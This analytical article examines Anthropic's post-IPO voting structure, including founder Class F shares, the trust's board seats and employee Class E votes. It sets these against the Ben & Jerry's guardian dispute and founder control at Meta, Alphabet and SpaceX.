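The pledge reduces the founders' personal interest in a high share price, which should make it easier for them to delay a profitable model. It is less reassuring to investors, who usually want the people in charge to lose money when shareholders do. The pledge may also affect the founders less than it appears to, because someone who plans to give away $16 billion may care a lot about whether it becomes $30 billion.

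### When the founders disagree

The seven members of the founders' company, Founder LLC, decide by majority how to use its share, so any four of them can direct the vote. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, names the members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom Anthropic describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member.

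If its members cannot form a majority, the founders' company generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), this means a majority of the continuing founders, those who are still members.

Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a merger. Class A holders vote 70 percent for it and 30 percent against. The Class F votes then also divide 70 to 30, and the merger passes by the same margin it would have had without Class F.

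Anthropic warns that Class A holders "generally" cannot affect the outcome of a stockholder vote. A deadlock among the founders is an exception, and the rule gives them a good reason to settle their disputes privately. If they split evenly, it also gives either half some bargaining power, because that half can leave the decision to the public by refusing to agree. With all seven founders in place, a deadlock could happen only if someone abstained or they had more than two options.

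### How few people could hold the majority vote

Class F disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Until then, Class F's voting power stays the same even as founders leave and fewer people can direct it.

| Founders remaining | Votes needed for a majority | Is an even split possible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes, 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | No |
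| 4 | 3 | Yes, 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| 2 or fewer | The 90-day period begins | Yes, if two remain |

So two founders could hold the majority vote indefinitely, as long as a third remained a member. Those two could be the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who now need two of the other five founders to agree with them. If only one of those five remained, the siblings would not need anyone else's agreement.

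Even fewer founders might be able to use the share for a short time. If the majority rule continues to apply during the 90 days, two remaining founders could use the share if both agreed, and a single remaining founder could use it alone. Ninety days is long enough to hold a stockholder vote on a merger.

Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, says that a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for "cause", a legal term that usually means serious misconduct. The draft also counted founders' successors towards the minimum of three. If founders can pass on their places, Class F could outlast all seven of them, and its expiry rule would protect investors much less than it seems to.

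If the board dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive because it had lost confidence in him, as OpenAI's board had in Sam Altman, and not for "cause", he would apparently remain a member of the founders' company. He and three other founders could then keep him on the board, and the next chief executive would have to answer to him as a director.

### Following a contested appointment

The founders can't use Class F stock to vote on the trust's four directors, but insiders can influence the one whose seat needs an additional approval. If the board's nominating and governance committee refuses the trust's candidate for that seat, the choice goes to the employees. Their Class E stock appears to exist largely for this case. This reading fits Popular AI's description of Class E as a vote on specified protections and Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees can together overrule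 the trust.

Suppose the trustees agree to nominate a safety researcher who has publicly argued that Anthropic releases models too quickly. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan hold the three unrestricted seats, and only the restricted seat is empty.

The nominating committee now considers the candidate. Daniela Amodei, a member, argues that the board needs someone who has run a large business. The argument is reasonable, since Anthropic took in $17 billion in a single quarter, but an executive who didn't want a critic on the board might say the same thing. The committee rejects the candidate.

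The employees then vote. If they support the trust, the researcher joins the board and the trust's directors hold four of the seven seats. If they support the committee, the trustees have to find someone else, and until they do, the trust has three directors and the founders can elect three. A board divided this way can't easily dismiss the chief executive.

The trustees might be able to get round the refusal by asking one of their three other directors to take the restricted seat, which the committee would find hard to oppose. They could then give the researcher the unrestricted seat that director had left. Unless the charter forbids this, the committee can keep a particular person off the board only if none of the trust's other directors is willing to switch seats. The committee's power would still matter, because the trust needs a fourth director to have a majority.

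Anthropic's employees are in some ways a good choice to settle such a dispute. They know more about the company's safety work than any outside investor does, and many joined because of its mission. The co-founders hold no Class E stock, so they can't vote twice.

But the founders run the company that hires, promotes and dismisses these voters. Many employees also own Anthropic stock or options, and a director who delays releases might cost them money. Employees would probably have more time to think than OpenAI's staff had in 2023, but the trustees would still have to explain their choice to people who work for the founders.

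### The board while the founders remain, and afterwards

The new charter removed the preferred stockholders' board seat, which loops had listed as Yasmin Razavi's, and left outside investors without a seat of their own. Class F and Class A holders together elect three directors. Two are Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Anthropic had not named the third as of late September. Preferred investors commonly lose such rights when a company goes public, but at most companies they then get ordinary votes that might decide an election.

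Daniela Amodei can sit on the nominating and governance committee because Anthropic has a controlled-company exemption. KSL attributes Anthropic's controlled status to the trust's power over the board, not to the founders' majority vote, so the exemption would probably continue after the founders left, as long as the trust kept its share.

The safety and risk committee is more independent. Both its members, Narasimhan and Liddell, hold their seats through the trust, and neither works for Anthropic. They have no background in AI safety, though Narasimhan runs a drug company, where he has to weigh a product's benefits against its dangers. Hastings, who also holds his seat through the trust, is the lead independent director.

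When Class F disappears, the directors will move to staggered three-year terms. The board will divide into three groups of similar size, so with seven seats, two or three would come up for election each year. Companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer with most of the votes would need two annual elections to win most of the seats. KSL notes that most large American companies now elect every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to stockholders.

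Staggered terms would add little protection while the trust could still elect four of the seven directors, because a hostile buyer could win every other seat and remain in the minority. They would matter much more if the founders had lost their majority vote and the trust had lost that power, because they would at least slow the buyer down. That delay could matter to Anthropic, which has long warned about AI falling into authoritarian hands.

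The end of Class F would also give ordinary investors real power over mergers and charter changes for the first time since the listing. If the founders keep their pledge, charities will receive about 1.3 billion shares, roughly 17 percent of the Class A stock. Charities often sell donated shares, but those that kept them could become an important group of voters just as the founders lost control.

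### Why Anthropic wants its founders in charge

Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and, unlike many founding teams, have stayed together. Anthropic also says it has a "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture in which safety work and capability work reinforce each other.

Anthropic says in its filing that it has forgone revenue, for example by choosing not to develop models that generate images or video so that it can use its computers for research and safety. The Reuters report also says that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. Public investors might object to such decisions, and a fund that bought enough shares could campaign to replace the directors responsible. But the founders could defeat that campaign, because their Class F shares give them a majority of the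 vote.

These examples support the claim that the founders will sometimes put other goals ahead of sales. But the founders made these decisions before Class F existed, so the examples don't show that they needed a guaranteed majority. Anthropic could reply that it chose its private investors, and that those investors had accepted the mission, whereas anyone can buy shares on Nasdaq. That difference matters to some extent, but the trust could already elect most of the directors, and public investors would have had no vote on those seats.

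Sharing the vote among seven people is safer than giving it to one. The Reuters report contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls personally. Dario Amodei needs three colleagues to agree with him, and four of the other six could vote against keeping him on the board. But several of them work under him, including Brown, the chief compute officer. They can restrain him only if they are willing to vote against their boss and longtime colleague.

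### Objections from investors and scholars

Lichtenberg notes that large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, mostly because stockholders need votes to replace leaders who perform badly. The Reuters journalists write that some visionary chief executives created great value but later suffered for ignoring their investors. Anthropic warns that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, and reduce the value of Class A stock.

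The voting structure seems to have deterred few buyers, since Anthropic sold more shares than planned at a higher price than expected. Two investors who spoke to Krudy's magazine were sceptical, but one thought the valuation was too high and the other preferred to wait for a better time to buy. The strong demand does not show that investors approve of the voting structure, because they can object to it in principle and still buy the stock if they expect to make money.

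In the podcast *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed with Roberto Tallarita what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita is an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies unequal voting rights and companies that promise to serve others besides their stockholders.

Class F shares protect the founders' commitment from investors who want them to abandon it, but don't stop the founders from abandoning it themselves. If the founders came to think a dangerous release was necessary, Class A holders who disagreed could not outvote them. The trust's directors could still intervene, so control of the fourth seat matters a great deal.

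Anthropic's spending commitments and its rivals may also put stronger pressure on the founders. Souissi puts the company's computing and infrastructure commitments at about $901 billion at the end of September. Anthropic could cancel about $186 billion of that or owed it only under certain conditions. Whoever holds the votes, it has to sell a great deal of AI to pay for the rest. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down AI development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. If he is right, the founders may still release models at the pace their competitors set, even though other stockholders can't outvote them.

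The change from one-share-one-vote also bears on whether Anthropic has outgrown its checks. Its founders acquired a new privilege when the company was worth more than a trillion dollars, rather than keeping an old one that growth had made more important. Existing stockholders must have approved the change, because a Delaware company can't amend its charter in this way without their consent. They could do so knowing that the listing would make their shares easy to sell, while the people who bought those shares had no say in the terms.

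### What outside stockholders cannot decide

As long as four founders vote together, no outside investor can change the result of a general stockholder vote. These votes cover the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, any merger that needs stockholders' approval, and most changes to the charter. They also include advisory votes on execut pay, which was nearly $18 million for Dario Amodei for 2025, and proposals from other stockholders, such as one asking Anthropic to publish more about its safety tests.

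Investors have no vote on which directors the trust chooses, who becomes a trustee, or whether Anthropic trains and releases a particular model. Stockholders rarely vote on products, but at most companies they can replace directors whose decisions they dislike.

Other stockholders keep a few powers. Delaware law sometimes gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter change that would harm that class in particular. The founders' Class F votes would not count in such a vote, though their Class A shares would. Holders with at least $2 million of stock can sue under the public benefit corporation statute. Any stockholder can also sell, and a falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. It would also hurt the employees who own its stock, some of whom might then be less willing to side with the founders in a Class E vote.

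## Ben and Jerry's and the case against self-appointed guardians

Outside investors in Anthropic can neither outvote its founders nor choose its trustees. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think people like the trustees pose their own risk. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' returns and who choose their own successors. The only company Fried and Reiter know of that deliberately tried this before Anthropic is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

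### The board Unilever could not replace

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They sold shares to the public in 1984 but kept control through dual-class stock. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company.

To buy Ben and Jerry's, Unilever accepted an unusual board with 11 seats. Unilever filled two, and the other nine went to independent directors. These directors elected their own successors, and only they could remove one of their own.

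Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board looked after the social mission, the company's charitable giving and the "essential integrity" of the brand. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark for any use that a majority of directors reasonably thought would damage the brand.

For two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. By the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not do so until 2022.

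### The dispute over sales in Israel

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop those sales, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took up the issue. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

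The Unilever-appointed chief executive added a line to the announcement, against the board's wishes, saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board disowned the line in a statement to NBC. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so Fried and Reiter argue that the board could pull the company out of the territories only by pulling it out of Israel altogether.

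At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names, so he no longer needed his licence renewed.

The board then sued Unilever. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy Palestinian almonds. The board sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked its public statements.

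In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out Mittal and two other directors, and it required the rest to sign its code of conduct. They resigned instead, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board.

The fight was still going in June 2026, when Cohen accused Magnum of destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump, while Magnum called Ben & Jerry's a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). In August a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against Unilever but kept those about payments and governance (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). Magnum has since alleged that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as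 chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

### How guardians might do too much

Fried and Reiter build their case in four steps:

1. Guardians can override investors, but investors cannot replace them. They are "agents without principals".
2. Their mission is open-ended. A company can pay its managers in shares and watch the price, but it has no comparable measure of whether humanity is better off, so it cannot reward guardians for serving the mission well.
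3. Guardians therefore lack both the threat of dismissal and the financial incentives that discipline other directors.
4. They may then harm investors and also defeat their own mission.

The arrangement is meant to let guardians give up profit, so harm to investors alone would not prove that it had failed. Fried and Reiter count it as a failure only when both investors and the mission lose. They call that outcome "double trouble" and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk". The ice cream company's directors wanted to end sales in the territories, but Zinger ended up with the permanent right to sell there.

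The argument is better at showing that guardians can make costly mistakes than at showing who would do the job better. Directors who answer to investors have a reason to avoid expensive blunders, but also to neglect the mission whenever it costs money. Fried and Reiter accept this. They say they don't know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI, and they don't claim that guardians always do harm.

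### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Charities have controlled some large listed companies for decades. The Hershey Trust has about 80 percent of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and its trustees choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, apart from those elected by employees.

Fried and Reiter think the examples of the Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because both charities need their companies to make money. The Hershey Trust uses its income from Hershey to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation must give its company a stable base and fund medical research, hospital work and other good causes. If profits fall, both have less to spend on their missions. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, may require it to abandon a lucrative product.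 Hershey's directors must also put stockholders first, as at any ordinary Delaware corporation, while OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' returns when deciding safety matters.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's Foundation also pays for its grants from its stake in the company. Fried and Reiter concede that this gives the Foundation's directors some reason to want profits.

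### The complaint that guardians do too little

Most critics have the opposite worry. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a listed company and plans to raise its profits by polluting. Each small stockholder would prefer a clean company but sells anyway, knowing that one sale will hardly affect the outcome. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and have the company pollute before a bidder can take over. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift".

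OpenAI and Anthropic tried the obvious remedy of weakening stockholders, but *Amoral Drift* argues that both companies then gave people with more power than stockholders a reason to pursue profit. It calls these people "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own shares and whom the company cannot do without. Employees who own shares can damage the company by leaving, and they gain a great deal if a risky product succeeds, whereas employees on a plain salary want a stable employer. OpenAI's staff had a lot to protect, because the company's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares.

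One remedy would be to give employees more shares if the company met safety targets. Someone would have to measure safety, though, and shares that pay out after three years would do little to deter harm that appears later. *Amoral Drift* suggests having a body like Anthropic's trust judge whether the targets were met, but it also identifies a weakness in the trust. Stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they would be unlikely to sue trustees who let the company take profitable risks. The trust agreement that Anthropic published in 2026 also lets a few others sue, but not the public.

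Tallarita (2023) published *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* weeks after Altman's return. According to Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, Tallarita pointed out that Microsoft could in effect buy OpenAI without paying its shareholders, by hiring Altman and his team. Any company that restrains itself faces this problem if its talent can move to one that doesn't. Even with a perfect contract against profit-seeking, a company would struggle to raise money, because investors could choose a rival that promised less restraint.

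He also doubted that control over a company would help if its AI became uncontrollable, because the board might be unable to turn it off. He suggested appointing directors with more varied views and more time for the job, but only as a stopgap. He wrote that corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", in a passage quoted by Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). Fried and Reiter similarly advise regulators not to count on companies installing guardians voluntarily. They expect that guardians at one or two companies would achieve little, because rivals without guardians would take up whatever those companies abandoned.

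### Both complaints at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, which fits both complaints. Fried and Reiter think the directors did too much and nearly wiped out the investors. The episode ended with Altman in charge and most of the directors gone. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, whom their paper counts among the most safety-minded people at OpenAI, later left to start competing companies. *Amoral Drift* emphasises the board's surrender, which it treats as a victory for employees and Microsoft.

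The claim that the directors gave in to superstakeholders is better supported than the claim that they defeated their own mission. WilmerHale's review found that the dismissal did not arise from safety concerns, though later testimony complicates that finding. Murati and Sutskever did not leave until 2024, possibly for other reasons.

Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat the episode soon. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good, and its engineers could still take abandoned projects elsewhere. They think these directors may even be tempted to put profit first. But they expect the danger of a breakdown to grow over decades, because nobody can predict who the guardians will be or what they will care about, just as nobody in 2000 expected Ben and Jerry's board to fight its owner over Israel.

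Anthropic's failsafe, which the paper calls a "kill switch", was meant to let a large majority of stockholders override the trustees. The table shows why such a power reduces one risk and raises the other.

| Guardians' decision | If investors cannot remove them | If investors can remove them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block a dangerous product | The block holds | Investors may overturn a sound decision |
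| Block a safe product by mistake | The company loses money for nothing | Investors can correct the mistake |
| Allow a dangerous but profitable product | The release goes ahead | The release probably still goes ahead, since investors profit from it |

The power to remove trustees can have an effect even if no one uses it, because trustees who fear removal may never try to block anything. Fried and Reiter expect investors not to use it when humanity really is at risk, partly for fear of public criticism. That is plausible if everyone agrees about the danger, but in a real dispute the evidence would probably be unclear, and investors would have a financial reason to believe those who say the risk is low.

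The power to remove directors is much weaker in OpenAI's charter. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the for-profit company's directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.

### What two failures can prove

The paper's evidence against guardians whom investors can't remove comes from two companies. If such arrangements had only a one-in-four chance of breaking down, both would still break down one time in sixteen. Ben & Jerry's board also worked for 21 years without a public breakdown. Ordinary boards have disasters too, and Fried and Reiter don't say how often, which leaves no rate for comparison.

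The paper also leaves out cases where guardians may have succeeded quietly. Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's safety committee had formally asked for two delays to models, and nothing suggests that either caused a crisis. The paper, dated 3 May, does not discuss those delays. A failed dismissal is widely reported, but if a committee stops a dangerous model, outsiders may never learn what it prevented.

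The ice cream case is a poor guide to safety decisions in other ways. Most of the harm to Unilever came from customers, politicians and pension funds reacting to a political statement. A company whose board delayed an AI model would lose sales but might gain public support. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a company can usually release a delayed model later but may be unable to undo the harm from one it released too soon.

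It is unclear whether Ben & Jerry's guardians had too much power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that the structure exposed the mission to an unchecked parent company. Unilever transferred the Israeli business over the board's objections, and Magnum later changed the rules on who could serve on the board. Fried and Reiter reply that the directors are contesting Magnum's changes in court and that both sides had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. But the directors failed to end the sales because Unilever could bypass them, and that supports giving guardians more power at least as strongly as it supports giving them less.

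The financial damage is also uncertain. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it published disappointing results that same week. A headline the paper cites for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices.

Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers, but he doesn't name the dispute or the side that called him. Readers can check much of the story against public court filings, though Unilever submitted many of them, including the one in which it described Mittal's focus on the conflict as reckless.

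Anthropic has also changed since the paper appeared, as Fortune (2026) reported on 1 June, the day the company filed confidentially to go public. Fried and Reiter had expected new share sales to dilute the founders, making it harder for them to obstruct the kill switch. Instead, the listing gave the founders a guaranteed majority, so investors who buy shares only for the money can no longer count on being able to remove the trustees without the founders' support. The trustees can also do less damage than Fried and Reiter feared, because they no longer choose a majority of the board on their own.

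## Founder control at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and newer laboratories

The founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX hold most of the votes in their companies, so other stockholders cannot elect a board that the founders oppose. The founders have kept this power while selling most of the stock to other people, usually by holding shares that carry ten votes each. None of the three companies has a mission guardian.

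### The arithmetic of ten-vote shares

Fortune (2026) explains that dual-class companies typically give founders and insiders ten or even 20 votes a share, while ordinary shares carry one. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *b* of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else owns one-vote shares. If the total number of shares is 1, the founder has 10*b* votes and the others have 1 − *b*. The founder's part of the vote is therefore

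10*b* / (10*b* + 1 − *b*) = 10*b* / (1 + 9*b*).

If a founder's shares carry 10 votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder with 14 percent of the equity has 1.4 / 2.26, or about 62 percent, of the votes. The founder keeps a majority as long as their stake, *b*, is above 1/11, or about 9.1 percent, which is where 10*b* = 1 − *b*. With 20 votes a share, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

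| Founder's part of the equity | Votes with ten-vote shares | Votes with 20-vote shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 17% | 29% |
| 5% | 34% | 51% |
| 9.1% (1/11) | 50% | 67% |
| 14% | 62% | 77% |
| 30% | 81% | 90% |

A founder who starts with 14 percent of a company's shares, each carrying ten votes, can lose the voting majority in two ways. The company could issue more one-vote shares, though it would have to increase its total number of shares by 54 percent. The founder could also sell shares, which usually convert to one vote each when outsiders buy them, but could sell about a third of the holding and still have a majority. Neither would end the majority held by Anthropic's Class F share, because its votes adjust to stay at 50.1 percent.

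### Mark Zuckerberg at Meta

Meta closely matches the simple formula. In April 2026 it had about 2.196 billion one-vote Class A shares and 342 million ten-vote Class B shares, according to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Class B shares therefore made up 13.5 percent of the stock but carried 60.9 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, chairman and chief executive, owns nearly all the Class B shares. Meta could issue another 1.2 billion Class A shares, over half as many as it has now, before Class A holders could outvote him.

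Eleven of Meta's twelve directors are independent, according to its *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). They could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his own shares to elect new directors who would reappoint him, without anyone else's support. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive needed the support of Microsoft and 700 employees to reverse his dismissal in 2023.

Outside stockholders regularly ask Meta to change its voting structure. In 2026, NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan proposed moving to one vote per share over seven years, according to Boardroom Alpha, which analyses company filings. Meta's board opposed the proposal, arguing that the existing structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term and that the board already provides robust independent oversight.

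Stockholders voted on 27 May. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists about 1.31 billion votes for the proposal and 3.65 billion against, or 26.5 percent support. Most of the votes against were probably Zuckerberg's. *Meta AGM Results*, a post on a corporate governance blog, subtracts his 3.42 billion votes from the total against and finds that 85.2 percent of the remaining votes supported the change.

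| Item | Support in the official count | Estimated support without Zuckerberg's votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results separately for each class of stock | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessments of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Re-elect Zuckerberg as a director | 93.6% | 79.4% |
| Re-elect John Elkann as a director | 82.7% | 44.6% |

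These estimates assume that Zuckerberg cast all his votes with the board, and they include the votes of other insiders. Even so, small errors could not explain the gap on equal voting. Most outside investors wanted to keep Zuckerberg as a director and to have the power to remove him. They apparently did not want Elkann, who attended fewer than three-quarters of his meetings, but he kept his seat.

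The proposals about AI would have failed by a wide margin even without Zuckerberg's votes. About two-thirds of outside votes opposed a proposal for a report on how Meta oversees the use of data in AI. Some of those investors may have accepted the board's argument that Meta already had good practices and disclosures. Equal voting rights for all shares would make Zuckerberg answer to investors, but these results give little reason to expect investors to demand more caution about AI.

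### Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of stock. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and Class C shares have none. Class B is only 6.9 percent of the stock but has 59 percent of the vote. It would have about 43 percent if all the other shares had one vote each, but its share is higher because about 45 percent of Alphabet's stock is Class C. Alphabet can also sell more Class C stock to raise money without reducing its founders' voting power.

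Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about 52 percent of the votes but less than 11 percent of the stock, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a stockholder proposal on the website of PRI, a network of investors. Like the proposal at Meta, it suggested phasing out unequal voting over seven years. About 31 percent of the votes at Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026 supported it, or an estimated 96 percent without the insiders' votes.

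The founders' control is less absolute at Alphabet than at Meta for two reasons. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone, so other stockholders could decide a vote on which the two disagreed. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is also not a founder, and the board can dismiss him if Page and Brin don't object. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists all three men among the ten nominees for the board.

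### Google DeepMind's missing independence

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google and has no public stockholders of its own. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. One idea was a legal structure like a nonprofit's. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023.

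Anthropic's founders could write a trust into their company's charter because they controlled the company when they designed the trust. DeepMind's founders had already sold their company to Google, so they needed Google's consent to limit its power. They wanted an outside check before their models became central to Google's business. Now that the models are central, Google has more to lose by granting one.

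Google's management therefore chooses DeepMind's leader. On 5 August 2026 Pichai announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, would hand over to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that staff learned of the change at the end of the working day in London. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai but did not receive Hassabis's title of chief executive. An interview published on 29 November 2026 described him as the laboratory's chief.

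In their messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis present the handover as voluntary. Hassabis wrote that he had "decided that now is the right time" to give up day-to-day operations so he could concentrate on artificial general intelligence and its effects. Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed such a role. Neither mentioned a vote by Alphabet's directors, though the board may well have discussed the change in private.

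It's hard to know how freely Hassabis chose. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that several top researchers had left for competitors. A company might replace a leader for such reasons and let him announce it as his own decision. But Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day, so the new titles may only have formalised the existing arrangement.

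Hassabis is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. At an independent company, the chair leads the board that supervises the chief executive, but the two messages describe him as advising DeepMind's managers. If he objected to a release, he could raise it with Pichai, but nothing in the announcement gives him the power to block the release.

Alphabet's stockholders had no vote on the handover, but they could sell their shares. The stock fell around 5 percent on the news, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Investors were also reacting to the departure of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who left to start a public benefit corporation with three colleagues. Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company left room for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Page and Brin's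 votes protect Alphabet's leaders from a takeover, but Dean evidently still felt some financial pressure.

### From xAI to SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had given up its public benefit status by May 2024, and the public it had promised to benefit had no vote on the change. Musk had first sued OpenAI a few months earlier, alleging that it had abandoned its mission.

In March 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company, acquired the owner of the social network X, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both transactions as between companies under common control. Because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, he could influence the price on each side.

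SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June, and the offering raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Anyone who buys stock to gain a say in how Musk develops AI now has to invest in SpaceX's rocket business too. The preliminary prospectus, dated 3 June, showed that these shareholders would have little say.

Musk was to have about 82.3 percent of the votes after the listing, once the banks had used their option to buy extra shares. Nearly all of his votes come from Class B stock, which has ten votes a share. This stock includes 1.3 billion restricted shares, which have about a fifth of all the votes. They will become fully his only if he meets performance and other conditions, but he can vote them in the meantime.

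Class B holders also elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up to a whole number, in a separate vote. That is five directors on a nine-member board. This right lasts as long as any Class B share exists. The class can block certain mergers and any change to its own rights.

### Dismissing Musk or selling his stake

SpaceX's charter requires a majority of Class B votes to remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk holds over 90 percent of those votes, so he can be dismissed only if he votes against himself, as a letter from overseers of investment funds pointed out (Fortune, 2026). The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the provision "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

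At Meta, independent directors could still dismiss Zuckerberg. He might soon return, but he would have to replace them publicly, which would draw attention to the dispute. SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk by themselves. If they lost confidence in him, they could only resign or try to persuade him to leave.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, warn that Musk could sell much of his stock without weakening his control. Based on the share counts in the prospectus, other people would own about 477 million Class B shares after the listing. Class B shares normally become Class A shares when sold, so Musk could keep a majority of the remaining Class B stock by holding slightly more than 477 million Class B shares, which is less than 4 percent of the company. He would no longer have a majority of the ordinary vote, but he would still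 choose most of the directors, and nobody could dismiss him without his consent.

The 1/11 limit therefore doesn't apply to SpaceX. Musk agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the listing, and he may never want to sell. But the charter would let him keep control with a much smaller financial interest than Zuckerberg has in Meta.

Musk's control of SpaceX could continue after his death. Class B shares keep their ten votes each if they pass to family members or to certain trusts, and SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain permitted entities. Bebchuk and Kastiel note that the prospectus doesn't identify the people who would inherit his control or manage the trusts, so investors can't judge whether they would run the company well.

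### Stockholders' right to sue SpaceX

Stockholders who cannot remove a leader might still take him to court. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its bylaws limit such suits in several ways:

- Disputes about the company's governance, and even claims under federal securities law, must go to the Texas Business Court.
- If another court refuses to transfer a case there, the stockholder must generally go to private arbitration in Houston.
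- Stockholders give up their right to a jury, and they cannot combine their claims in a class action unless SpaceX agrees.
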